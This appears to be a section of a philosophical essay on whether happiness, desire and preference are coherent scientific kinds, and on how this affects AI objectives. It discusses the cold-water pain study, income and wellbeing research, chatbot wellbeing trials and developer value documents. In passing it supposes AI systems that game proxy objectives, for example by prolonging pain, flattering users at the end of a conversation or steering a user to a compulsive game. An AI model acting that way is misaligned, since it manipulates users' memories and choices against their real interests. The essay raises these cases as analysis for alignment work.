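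Suppose Anna spends a year looking after her ill mother. If a phone app asked at random moments how she felt, most of her answers would be low, because she is tired and much of the work is dull. These answers measure her momentary feeling. If a friend asked later what the year had been like, she might describe her remembered feeling as hard but lovely, thinking mainly of the last few weeks, when her mother was recovering. If a survey asked how satisfied she is with her life as a whole, she might answer 8 out of 10, because she did what she thinks a daughter should do. Researchers call this judgement life satisfaction or life evaluation.

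We could also ask whether the year was good for her. She gave up a promotion and grew closer to her mother, and neither her feelings nor her opinion obviously settles whether the gain outweighed the loss. Philosophers usually use "wellbeing" only for this sense, how well a life goes for the person living it. Psychologists often use it for all four senses.

### An extra half-minute of cold water

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) tested the common assumption that people's memory of an experience is a fair summary of how it felt. In the study, 32 male students each held a hand in cold water twice, turning a dial throughout to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. The short trial lasted 60 seconds, with the water at 14 °C. The long trial, with the other hand, repeated those 60 seconds and added 30 more, during which the experimenters warmed the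 water to about 15 °C. Most students found the extra 30 seconds less unpleasant, but still unpleasant. Afterwards they chose which trial to repeat.

| | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the water | 60 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Average discomfort after 60 seconds | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Average discomfort at the end | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Students who chose to repeat it | 10 | 22 |

The long trial contained all the pain of the short one and half a minute more, yet 69% of the students chose it. Kahneman and his colleagues explained this with a pattern they had found before, in which people judge an unpleasant episode by roughly the average of its worst moment and its last, and mostly ignore how long it lasted. That average is 8.4 for the short trial and 7.0 for the long one. The pattern also fits the differences between students, since 17 of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points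 chose the long trial, while the 11 who found the warmer water no better split almost evenly.

An AI system told to minimise momentary pain would always pick the short trial, while one told to minimise bad memories would pick the long trial for most people. The second system would also have a reason to prolong other painful things so that they ended gently. In an earlier experiment, people read discomfort ratings that someone had supposedly given every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it only added five more minutes of discomfort.

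Following people's choices would not avoid the problem, because a reward model fitted to the students' choices would score the long trial about 0.79 higher than the short one. Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake and doubt that anyone would keep a hand in slowly warming water if someone offered a dry towel after the first minute. Most of the students knew which trial had lasted longer but didn't use the information, and one muttered when comparing the two, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense."

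Preferring the longer trial is an unusually clear error, because it contains the whole shorter trial and nobody named anything worthwhile in the extra half-minute. But a better memory can be worth some pain. Kahneman and colleagues point out that memories of a medical treatment may affect whether patients follow their doctor's advice. They also describe a dilemma for doctors. Few patients would agree in advance to extra pain just to improve a memory, but patients who had been through both versions of a procedure would generally choose to repeat the longer one. They say there may be no straightforward answer about which preference should count.

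The experiment was small, but a repeat without the dial gave a similar result, with 24 of 37 people choosing the long trial. Kahneman and Donald Redelmeier had also found that patients' ratings of a colonoscopy followed the pain of the worst and last moments, not the length of the procedure, which ranged from 4 to 69 minutes.

### Whether money raises every measure

The four senses might still be correlated in ordinary life. Income data can be used to check this, because researchers have measured how income relates both to people's feelings and to their judgements of their lives.

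In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 answers to a daily survey of Americans. People rated their lives on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best possible, and answered yes or no to questions about what they had felt the day before, such as enjoyment or worry. Their ratings of their lives kept rising with income, but their happiness rose and then flattened at an income somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. The two measures seemed to diverge at higher incomes, and journalists reported that money stops buying happiness at about $75,000.

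Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, doubted that yes-or-no questions about the past captured what people had felt. He used over a million real-time reports and found that feelings improved linearly with the logarithm of income, as steeply above $80,000 as below it. Doubling income from $100,000 to $200,000 therefore went with the same improvement as doubling it from $40,000 to $80,000.

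Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, as a third party, to find out why they disagreed. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and Emotional Well-Being*, reanalysed the real-time reports and found the flattening only among the least happy 20% of people. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the University of Pennsylvania's business school, happiness in the least happy group rises with income up to $100,000 and then stops rising, while it rises steadily in the middle group and faster above $100,000 in the happiest group.

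Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers blamed the earlier result on a ceiling effect. Suppose people say yes to "Were you happy yesterday?" whenever they felt better than 50 on a scale of 100. Someone who goes from 40 to 60 changes her answer, while someone who goes from 70 to 90 says yes both times. The question can detect people becoming less unhappy, but not happy people becoming happier. In effect, Kahneman and Deaton had measured unhappiness and labelled it happiness. Deaton took no part in the reanalysis, and the paper includes a note that readers should not assume he endorses its conclusions.

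For most people, both feelings and life judgements rise with income. This makes it safer to use one as a rough guide to the other in large groups, but it doesn't show that they are the same thing. Different things can increase together, as children's height and vocabulary do. The unhappy fifth matter to the designer of an AI system because people who are miserable despite a good income may be the most likely to ask it for help. All three studies compare people with different incomes, so they are weak evidence about what would happen to someone who got a raise.

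### Whether a survey can say who is happier

According to Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales*, economists came to associate "utility" with preferences rather than happiness, and effectively gave up on measuring people's feelings until some returned to the subject in the 1970s. The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang think happiness surveys have a more basic problem than a ceiling.

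Suppose a company asks the users of two versions of its chatbot how happy they are, with three possible answers.

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average if answers score 1, 2, 3 | Average if answers score 1, 2, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 10% | 70% | 20% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Version B | 30% | 40% | 30% | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Version A's users are happier on average if the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy" is as big as the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy", but version B's users are happier on average if it is three times as big. The survey establishes only the order of the answers. Both ways of scoring respect that order, so the survey can't show which is right.

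Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, prove a more general version of this. Each answer covers a range of feeling, and as Bond told Purdue University (2019), people who choose the same answer may differ in intensity in ways the surveys cannot measure. Even if version B had more people in the top category and fewer in the bottom one, its "very happy" users might be barely over the line while version A's were ecstatic. Researchers therefore have to assume something about how feelings are distributed, commonly that they follow a bell curve in each group. Bond and Lang show that this assumption ranks two groups reliably only if the two curves have exactly the same spread. If the spreads differ at all, stretching one end of the scale can reverse the ranking, and the answers fit the stretched scale equally well.

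*The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales: Empirical Results*, by Bond and Lang, reexamines nine well-known findings about happiness, including the effects of marriage, children and disability, and the dip in middle age. Another is the Easterlin paradox, the finding that richer people are happier than poorer ones although countries don't seem to get happier as they get richer. None of the nine holds up without some assumption about how happiness is distributed.

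Some researchers think the assumptions are reasonable. In 2022 Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald reported that the lower people rate a job, a home or a relationship, the more likely they are to leave it, and that the connection is nearly linear. This pattern would be unlikely if people's reasons for leaving had nothing to do with their ratings. It also suggests that people space the points of a scale fairly evenly, but only if their tendency to leave rises evenly with how bad they feel. Nobody can check that without another measure of feeling.

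The averages in my table are close and the spreads are very different, but a large improvement with little change in spread would still count as an improvement under most plausible ways of scoring. Killingsworth's real-time reports avoid the crude categories, but they don't show whether a step near the top of the scale is as big as a step in the middle. A company that replaces inferred preferences with a happiness survey still has to make assumptions that it cannot test with its data.

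### What philosophers take happiness to be

Hedonists think that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. If they are right, momentary feeling is the basic target, and memories matter only as further sources of pleasure or pain. The standard objection is that pleasures have no feeling in common. A warm bath, a finished crossword and the news that a friend has had a baby can all be pleasant, but it is hard to find a sensation they share. The philosopher Shelly Kagan suggested in reply that pleasantness might be like loudness, which a drum and a violin both have even though they sound very different.

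Other hedonists say that pleasures are the experiences people want while they are having them. This makes pleasure depend on desire, so any doubts about desire would also apply to pleasure, including doubts based on evidence that animals can want something without liking it. The comparison with loudness is better for a designer, because it would leave one quantity for an AI system to raise. If the objection is right, "pleasure" is a fragmented kind, and someone has to decide how to weigh different pleasures, such as doing a crossword and taking a bath, against each other.

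In *The Pursuit of Unhappiness* (2008), Daniel Haybron identifies happiness with a person's overall emotional condition, including her moods and how easily she falls into them, rather than with pleasure. Enjoying a cracker is a pleasure, but it makes no difference to whether someone is happy. On his view, a happy person is broadly at ease, engaged with what she is doing and cheerful, while an unhappy one is anxious, listless or sad. People can be wrong about whether they are happy. Someone who has lived with stress for years may have stopped noticing it, and would then report feeling fine to a mood-tracking app.

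Haybron is also sceptical of life satisfaction as a measure of happiness, because people's answers can depend on things other than how happy they are. Anna might say she is satisfied with her life out of gratitude, or because she is thinking of people who have it worse, and still be miserable most days. He does not think happiness is all there is to wellbeing either. If a woman is cheerful only because her husband and friends are deceiving her, most of us would hesitate to say that her life is going well.

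The philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova, in *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being* (2017), doubts that one theory of wellbeing could serve every purpose. A stranger who helps someone up after a fall and asks whether she is all right wants to know if she is hurt. A close friend who asks the same thing over dinner may want to know how her life is going, and a social worker may want to know whether she can cope at home. The person who fell could truthfully answer yes to the stranger and no to the friend. Alexandrova thinks the standards for "wellbeing" also change with context, and that scientists should build narrower theories for particular groups, such as children or patients. Her account of children's wellbeing includes developing the abilities they will need later as well as being curious and secure now, so a contented child who learned nothing would not be doing well.

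These philosophers all accept that some people are happy and some lives go well. An eliminativist about happiness would have to say that no state comes close to what people mean by the word, which is hard to believe for anyone who has lived with both a cheerful person and a depressed one. Alexandrova's view comes nearest to elimination, but a botanist can lack a general theory of weeds and still accept that weeds exist. Bond and Lang's argument is further away, since they doubt that surveys can rank groups by happiness, not that respondents have any. A designer who tells an AI system to make people happy is therefore giving it a goal that concerns something real, unlike a healer who has to drive out demons. But the system can make people happy in several ways, and the cold-water experiment shows that two of them can require opposite actions.

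### What developers say they are aiming for

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values that the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. It lists five things a helpful reply must take into account: the user's immediate request, the goal behind it, standards she has not mentioned, her right to make decisions about her own life, and her wellbeing.

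Suppose a programmer asks an AI assistant for help with a bug and says that her boss will fire her if she can't fix it. Her immediate desire is to get rid of this bug. Her final goal is probably a program that works, so the assistant should mention any other bugs, though it need not fix them. She might also expect, without saying so, that the program will stay in the same programming language. If she wants the bug fixed in a way that seems unwise, the assistant can say so but should then do it her way. Attending to her wellbeing might mean saying something about her stress.

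Askell and colleagues explain wellbeing as the user's "long-term flourishing", meaning how well their life goes. But they also want people to leave a conversation feeling better off, which is a matter of momentary or remembered feeling. The two usually agree. When they don't, feeling is much easier to measure and to improve. If people judge conversations as the students judged cold water, a chatbot could end a useless hour with a few warm sentences, and users would remember the hour more fondly.

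The constitution has a third test, for dependence. A user may rely on the system in ways she would endorse on reflection, as when someone wants a piece of code and doesn't want to learn to write it. Much like the test in Yudkowsky's proposal, this one depends on what she would judge.

For the rest, Askell and colleagues rely on what people have generally learned about how to be good for someone, instead of on a theory of the good life. Most people think that flattery and manipulation do harm, that moralising is disrespectful, and that honesty and encouraging someone's other relationships show care. This approach is probably wise, and fairly close to Alexandrova's advice to work with standards that suit the situation. It rules out a chatbot that flatters its users every evening. It helps less if Anna asks whether to give up a promotion to look after her mother, because accumulated wisdom supports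 both answers. The emphasis on her right to decide suggests that the system should then help her think it through and leave the choice to her.

OpenAI's counterpart is its Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes the aim as helping users make their own best decisions, partly by understanding their goals, clarifying their assumptions and giving criticism. The *Model Spec* (2025) illustrates how an immediate wish can mislead with a user who asks a system to clean up her desktop. It deletes all her files, which gives her a clean desktop but isn't what she meant. These passages are about what users want and decide, and they don't directly mention any of the four senses of happiness. They would be an account of wellbeing only if a good life consisted in reaching one's own goals.

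OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, however, says the company intends to optimise replies for "user benefit" and not for revenue. "Benefit" could mean any of the four. Leaving it vague is defensible. OpenAI writes that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions on a very broad scale, and a similar objection could apply to its view of what is good for Anna. But engineers cannot train a system to increase benefit without some measure of it, and whichever measure they choose will favour one sense over the others. OpenAI's safety category of emotional reliance already favours one sense, because it prioritises how well a person's life goes over enjoyment.

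### What happened to people who used chatbots

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people used a chatbot for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. Some typed, some spoke with a chatbot that had a neutral voice, and others with one that had a more engaging voice. Within each group, the researchers asked some people to talk about personal matters and others about impersonal ones, and let the rest choose. They measured four outcomes: how lonely people felt, how much they socialised with other people, how emotionally dependent they were on the chatbot, and whether their use had become a problem.

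The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that the voice chatbots seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence at first, but that the advantage shrank with heavy use. The abstract of the October revision reports no significant effects of the kind of chatbot or conversation people were assigned. People who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, whichever group they were in.

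This second result could mean that heavy use made people lonelier or that lonelier people used the chatbot more, because the researchers did not assign people an amount of use. The trial also cannot show whether people would have been better off without a chatbot, since everyone in it used one.

None of the four outcomes is simply happiness. The loneliness questions are closest to remembered feeling, because they ask people to sum up how they usually feel. Time spent with other people is part of a good life for most people, however it feels on a given evening. The questions about dependence and problematic use concern the person's relationship with the product. The trial did not measure how people judged their lives as a whole, so we cannot tell from it whether the heavy users were less satisfied with theirs.

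*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) used a narrower measure of social life and similarly found that 21 days with a companion chatbot did not significantly change people's social health or relationships. However, people who saw the chatbot as more human-like were more likely to say that it had affected their relationships with family and friends.

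The clearest case of two measures of wellbeing giving different results is a two-week experiment with first-year students. *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) compared students who exchanged daily messages with a supportive chatbot, students who exchanged them with another first-year student they didn't know, and students who wrote a one-sentence journal entry. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), students reported less negative mood after talking to the chatbot than after writing in the journal, and the chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did. After two weeks, though, only the students who had texted another student were less lonely. They were also the most likely to keep going once the study was over.

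A company that asked students about their mood after each conversation would conclude that its chatbot was working. If it asked about their loneliness on day 15 instead, it would get better results by introducing the students to each other.

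## Whether an objective needs its terms to name scientific kinds

Students who talk to a supportive chatbot may feel better each day without becoming any less lonely, so a system told to make them happier could aim to improve their daily mood, reduce their loneliness, or both. Other psychological words in AI objectives cause similar trouble. One response would be to allow only words that name scientific kinds, but judging by the table, that would rule out most of the objectives designers have proposed.

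| Kind | Main evidence | Likely fate | Objective affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief and desire as separate, sentence-like states | A small network stored 16 facts, with no part that stood for any one of them | Empty if people's memory works the same way and the concept requires separate states; otherwise revised | Satisfying the particular desire that moved someone |
| What people would want on reflection | A few new arguments can reverse someone's view of ethics | Real as a disposition, but with several possible results | Coherent extrapolated volition |
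| Desire as one state behind pursuit and pleasure | Rats without dopamine enjoyed sugar but would not eat | Fragmented | Feeds ranked by engagement |
| Preference as subjective value | Cells in monkeys followed the value of different drinks on one scale | Perhaps reduced, at least for simple choices | Raising the brain's value signal |
| Preference as the source of behaviour | Rats stop working for spoiled food after moderate training but not after long training | Fragmented, though researchers dispute the parts | Reward functions inferred from behaviour |
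| Preference as a standing state behind an answer | Ten people who judged pairs of chatbot answers twice repeated 68% of their choices | Empty for some unfamiliar questions, probably real for familiar ones | Reward models fitted to comparisons |
| Emotion | Across 202 studies, no bodily change was unique to one emotion | Fragmented, though fear or anger might be a single kind | Systems that recognise emotions |
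| Distress | Fear and the distress of separation seem to depend on different brain systems | Fragmented, unless all unpleasantness is one thing | Chatbots told to ease distress |
| Happiness | 22 of 32 students chose to repeat the longer of two painful trials | Fragmented into at least four senses | Telling a system to make people happy |

These verdicts rest on disputed evidence, and several could change. Only one kind in the table is a good candidate for reduction, and two might be empty, but only on demanding readings. Usually, what looked like one kind turns out to be several. So for most objectives, the question is whether a system can sensibly pursue something that is real but is not a single scientific kind.

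The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several reasons why scientists might drop a category even though its members exist. The category may depend too much on who is judging, cut across natural kinds, or support few useful generalisations. These faults matter less to a designer, who only needs the system to recognise what she means and bring it about.

### Weeding without botany

The category of weeds has all of these faults, yet a gardener told to weed a flower bed usually does it well. He knows roughly what the owner wants to grow, so he pulls up the nettles, and if he is unsure about the poppies he can ask. He doesn't need a botanical definition because the owner's purposes settle which plants count as weeds.

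An AI system could follow many instructions whose terms each cover several scientific kinds in the same way. If Anna asks it to keep her evenings free of stress, it can learn that she minds calls from work and doesn't mind a difficult crossword. A neuroscientist might find that "stress" covers five different states, but her request would be no harder to follow.

The comparison works less well for the word "want". When the gardener asks about the poppies, the owner answers by telling him what she wants, so her wants fix the meaning of "weed". Nothing similar is available to fix the meaning of "want" itself. The system can ask Anna whether wanting means what she pursues, what she enjoys or what she approves of on reflection, but her reply will most likely express her considered judgement, which is one of the three meanings in question.

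### Preference as a pattern of choices

Many economists avoid this problem by defining preference in terms of choice. On this behavioural reading, Anna prefers coffee to tea if she chooses coffee over tea, or would choose it if she had the option. The definition doesn't mention an inner state, so eliminativism doesn't threaten it.

Thoma (2021) defends this reading in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*. People choose out of habit, on impulse, from a sense of obligation or after long thought, and psychologists disagree about how each of these works. Thoma thinks it makes sense to leave the causes unspecified, as long as a model fits the choices. Decision theory then applies to any agent that chooses consistently, including rats and pigeons.

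Her main argument concerns how finely a model has to describe the options. Ordinary explanations mention broad desires, such as wanting coffee. But Anna may choose coffee on most mornings and tea before an important meeting, and her choices look consistent only if the model treats coffee on a calm day and coffee on a nervous day as different options. A complete model would also need separate options for days when she is late and days when the coffee is running out. Someone who explained Anna's taste for crisps by adding the picture on the packet to her reward function was doing much the same. Nobody plausibly has a separate attitude to each of these options. Thoma concludes that preferences in decision theory describe patterns of choice, from which we should infer broader desires.

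The usual objection to equating preferences with choices is that choices also depend on beliefs. In *Preferences*, Guala gives the example of Tony and Vincent, who both go to Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it better than Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony likes Pizza Vesuvio better but thinks it is closed. They make the same choice but have different preferences. Thoma had already replied to this kind of objection in *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020), arguing that economists need only a "limited mentalism" about the options. They should describe the options as the person sees them, and on that description Pizza Vesuvio was never one of Tony's options.

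This is a small concession for an economist, but an eliminativist who has given up belief would need another way to say what Tony's options were. Thoma allows that a chooser may merely "register" features of the situation, and a rough expectation that Pizza Vesuvio is closed might be enough for that.

Thoma's opponents, called mentalists, think that preferences are states of mind. She cites the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who thinks that to prefer one option to another is to judge it better, taking everything relevant into account. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, compare preferences to electrons, which physicists cannot see directly but accept because their best theories require them. Scientists normally accept what their best theories require, unless they have independent reasons to doubt those theories. The best theories of choice require something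 that functions as a preference, so economists should accept that preferences are real, unless economics is an exception.

The exception for independent doubts weakens this argument considerably. Evidence that people make up preferences when asked, or that several controllers produce their behaviour, is a reason to doubt theories that assume one stable preference order. The argument supports the existence of whatever states the best theory of choice requires, and there may be more of them than economists used to think.

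Dietrich and List make a stronger point about what choices don't reveal. They borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one, but offered only the medium and the small, he takes the small one. No fixed ranking of the apples explains both choices. He may be following a rule of politeness, trying to win his hosts' approval, or acting on a complicated preference about apples in context. All three explanations fit his choices, but they may predict different choices in situations nobody has observed. A system that buys his groceries needs the right explanation, because a polite man who likes large apples would want large ones at home.

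Guala rejects both readings. He takes preferences to be dispositions to choose that depend on beliefs and can arise from quite different mechanisms, so even a committee, which has no brain, can have preferences in this sense. He compares "preference" with "force", which is a useful general term in physics even though gravity and electromagnetism need separate theories. This fits the evidence for several controllers well, because they could all contribute to one disposition. But physicists know how to add a gravitational force to an electrical one, whereas Anna's disposition to choose combines her habits and her forecasts in whatever proportion governs her behaviour, and that proportion need not reflect how much each matters.

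Some other objections to the behavioural reading matter less here. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers the complaint that explaining a choice by a preference is circular if the preference is itself only a choice. An objective doesn't have to explain anything, so a designer can leave that dispute to economists.

The behavioural reading gives her a definite target, what people choose, so she no longer has to decide between pursuit, pleasure and approval. But it does this by favouring pursuit, so the cocaine users who kept pressing a button they called worthless would count as preferring it. Thoma, Guala, and Dietrich and List mainly discuss how to explain and predict choices, and none of these readings implies that it is good for people to get whatever they choose.

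### Whether science can empty a value term

Words such as "wellbeing" and "distress" have a different defence. People use them for things that matter to them, and an experiment alone cannot show that something doesn't matter. If scientists found that fright and guilt had nothing in common in the brain, Anna would still have reason to want relief from both. Yudkowsky's advice to "rescue" a value when science changes our picture of what we valued relies on a similar idea.

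Science can still provide part of an argument against a value. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, discuss the best-known arguments of this sort. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true, but you have lost your reason for holding it. Evolutionary debunking arguments hold that natural selection acted somewhat like the pill, shaping people's values because those values helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not they were correct.

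Such an argument needs two premises: that natural selection shaped our values, and that it would not have led us towards correct ones. Biologists can investigate the first, but the second is philosophical, and some philosophers deny that there are any correct values independent of what people care about. So even here, science alone doesn't show that the term refers to nothing. Dale and Saad call these arguments extremely controversial, but add that an AI system might change its values in response to an unsound one. Similarly, a system might abandon an instruction to satisfy desires because someone had persuaded it that desires don't exist.

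This defence seems right, but the designer needs more. If fright and guilt both matter to Anna, the system still needs a measure of how much fright is worth accepting to avoid a given amount of guilt.

### An option that nobody had considered

Suppose "what Anna wants" has two components, how strongly she is drawn to an option and how much she enjoys it. We can write each option as a pair of numbers, pull first and enjoyment second. An evening of tidying is (1, 1), a film is (2, 2) and dinner with friends is (3, 3).

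The designer gives the pull a weight w between 0 and 1 and gives the enjoyment the remaining weight, 1 − w:

score = w × pull + (1 − w) × enjoyment

The weight makes no difference for the familiar evenings. Dinner scores 3w + 3(1 − w), which is 3 for any w. A system could plan Anna's evenings for years without the designer finding out that the weight was wrong, or even that there was a weight to choose. More data about these evenings wouldn't help, because under the usual choice model Anna picks dinner over a film 73% of the time at every value of w.

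Then a more capable system finds or designs a game that Anna can't put down and doesn't enjoy, which is (6, 0).

| Evening | Score if w = 0.2 | Score if w = 0.5 | Score if w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Film (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dinner (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Game (6, 0) | 1.2 | 3 | 4.8 |

The game scores 6w and dinner scores 3, so a system will choose the game when w is above one half and keep choosing dinner when w is below it. At exactly one half the two tie, but a system that kept searching and found (7, 0) would choose that. A mistaken weight can lead to a much worse choice. If the right weight is 0.2 and a designer sets it at 0.8, Anna gets an evening barely better than tidying, and the designer believes it is the best she has ever had.

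This explains why people manage so well with fragmented kinds in daily life. Pull and enjoyment usually go together, as with most food and friends, so we rarely have to say which we mean. Similarly, if an owner dislikes weeds because they look untidy and crowd out her beans, her gardener needn't distinguish the two reasons until a nursery breeds a beautiful flower that kills beans. Fragmentation can do a great deal of harm once a system can find or create unfamiliar options.

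Any two measures that agree in ordinary cases may disagree in extreme ones, whether or not desire is fragmented. But if both measured a single quantity, researchers could find out which was wrong. If desire is fragmented, both of Anna's numbers may be accurate, just as her reported distress and her heart rate might both be, and no measurement will reveal how much weight to give each. Watching what she chooses would mostly measure the pull, and asking how she feels would mostly measure the enjoyment.

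A cautious designer who does not know the weight could let the system replace a familiar option only with one that is at least as good on both components. The game would fail this test, and an evening worth (4, 3.5) would pass because it beats dinner at every weight. But the system would also have to reject (10, 2.9), which most people would probably accept. The rule also works only if the designer has listed all the components. If approval on reflection is a third, Anna may still wish she had spent an evening worth (4, 4) differently.

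### When no component remains

An empty term causes a different problem. If no state in Anna comes close to what "desire" means, the two numbers to weigh don't exist, and even the familiar evenings have no scores. The objective then fails before the system finds anything new, and neither a better weight nor a more cautious rule can help.

If Anna had no preferences, the designer might not notice, because a reward model would still predict Anna's clicks. Once the designer noticed, she could openly aim at clicks, or she could ask what the original instruction was for, like a healer who learns there are no demons to drive out. Either way she would be choosing a new objective, whereas if preferences turned out to be of several kinds, she would only have to make the old one more precise.

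The word "desire" seems unlikely to refer to nothing, since the kind of behavioral patterns Dennett called real would remain even if nothing in the brain resembled a sentence.

### Theories of welfare without desire

Satisfying people's desires was a plausible objective only because it seemed to be good for them. Besides hedonism, there are two main kinds of theory about what is good for a person. According to desire-satisfaction theories, it is getting what she wants. According to objective-list theories, some things, such as friendship, knowledge and health, are good for her whether or not she wants or enjoys them.

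If there were no desires, a simple desire-satisfaction theory would imply that nothing had ever been good for anyone. Most people would rather give up the theory than accept that. But the theory can survive if the word "desire" merely covers several different kinds of state, because its defenders can say which kind counts.

In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) distinguishes wanting something in the behavioural sense, which is being disposed to try to get it, from being genuinely attracted to it, and argues that only attraction matters for wellbeing. One of his cases comes from Derek Parfit. Someone gets you addicted to a drug and gives you a lifetime's supply. Every morning you strongly desire an injection and immediately have one, and neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful. A simple desire-satisfaction theory implies that this improves your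 life, because you satisfy a strong desire every day. Heathwood's theory can deny this, because nothing about the injection appeals to you.

In another case, you and a friend both crave the last slice of a pizza. You say you are full so that your friend can have it, and you never regret this. You did what you most wanted, so a simple desire theory of well-being implies that you acted in your own interest, even though you obviously made a small sacrifice. Some philosophers would exclude desires about other people, but Heathwood objects that a devoted fan benefits when her team wins, and her desire is about other people. He would instead consider the way you wanted your friend to have the slice, since you were disposed to bring this about but were attracted to the pizza.

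If Heathwood is right, the behavioural reading of preference is the wrong one for measuring how well someone's life is going, even if it is useful for predicting what she will buy. His distinction also suggests that if Anna keeps reaching for her game but nothing about it appeals to her, playing it does her no good.

But genuine attraction need not be the "liking" that experimenters see in a rat's face. Heathwood also discusses a smoker who resists intense cravings for a month because he wants to quit. Heathwood proposes to exclude the desire to quit and count the cravings, which makes the month bad for the smoker even though quitting was wise. A craving is a kind of attraction, and it may owe more to "wanting" than to pleasure. If Anna craves her game in this way, Heathwood's theory seems to count playing it as a benefit, at least for that evening.

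Hedonism does better if the term "desire" refers to nothing, unless it defines pleasure in terms of desire. The rats that enjoyed sugar but would not eat suggest that pleasure can remain after an animal stops pursuing what it enjoys.

Eliminativism also threatens objective-list theories, though they look the safest, because most items on the usual lists involve the mind. Philosophers usually take knowledge to require belief, and friendship involves wanting things to go well for someone else. If there were no beliefs or desires, a list might be left with health and not much more. These theories also face the weighting problem whatever science finds, since a system could offer Anna perfect health but no friends. So a hedonist who learns that pleasure is fragmented is no worse off than someone who always thought that several things were good for people.

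Dale and Saad note that technical proposals often assume that AI systems should follow human preferences. In their classification of possible aims for AI systems, preferences are a psychological target, the kind that elimination would threaten. Preferences are a popular target partly because social scientists know how to measure them and engineers can train systems on them. But Dale and Saad doubt that preferences are the right target, since some people are sadists and humanity's moral record is poor. Elimination would add a second reason for doubt, because some of these preferences would not exist.

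Eliminativism is less of a threat to some other targets. An objective could be defined by the result of a procedure such as a referendum, since people can count votes without settling what a desire is. A procedure based on what people would prefer if they were fully rational is still partly psychological. A designer could also state a moral target directly, such as benefiting everyone who can feel, but she would then have to say what benefits them, which brings back the three theories of welfare.

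Dale and Saad suggest that a designer whose values have been undermined can rely on other values unaffected by the argument, fall back on a principle for acting under moral uncertainty, or use the system only where the doubtful values make no difference. The last option suits a fragmented kind especially well. An assistant that books Anna's trains can treat her choices as her preferences, because she is nearly always glad to have taken the trains she chooses. Choices alone are not enough for a system that designs her entertainment, and they are far less adequate for one that could shape everyone's future.
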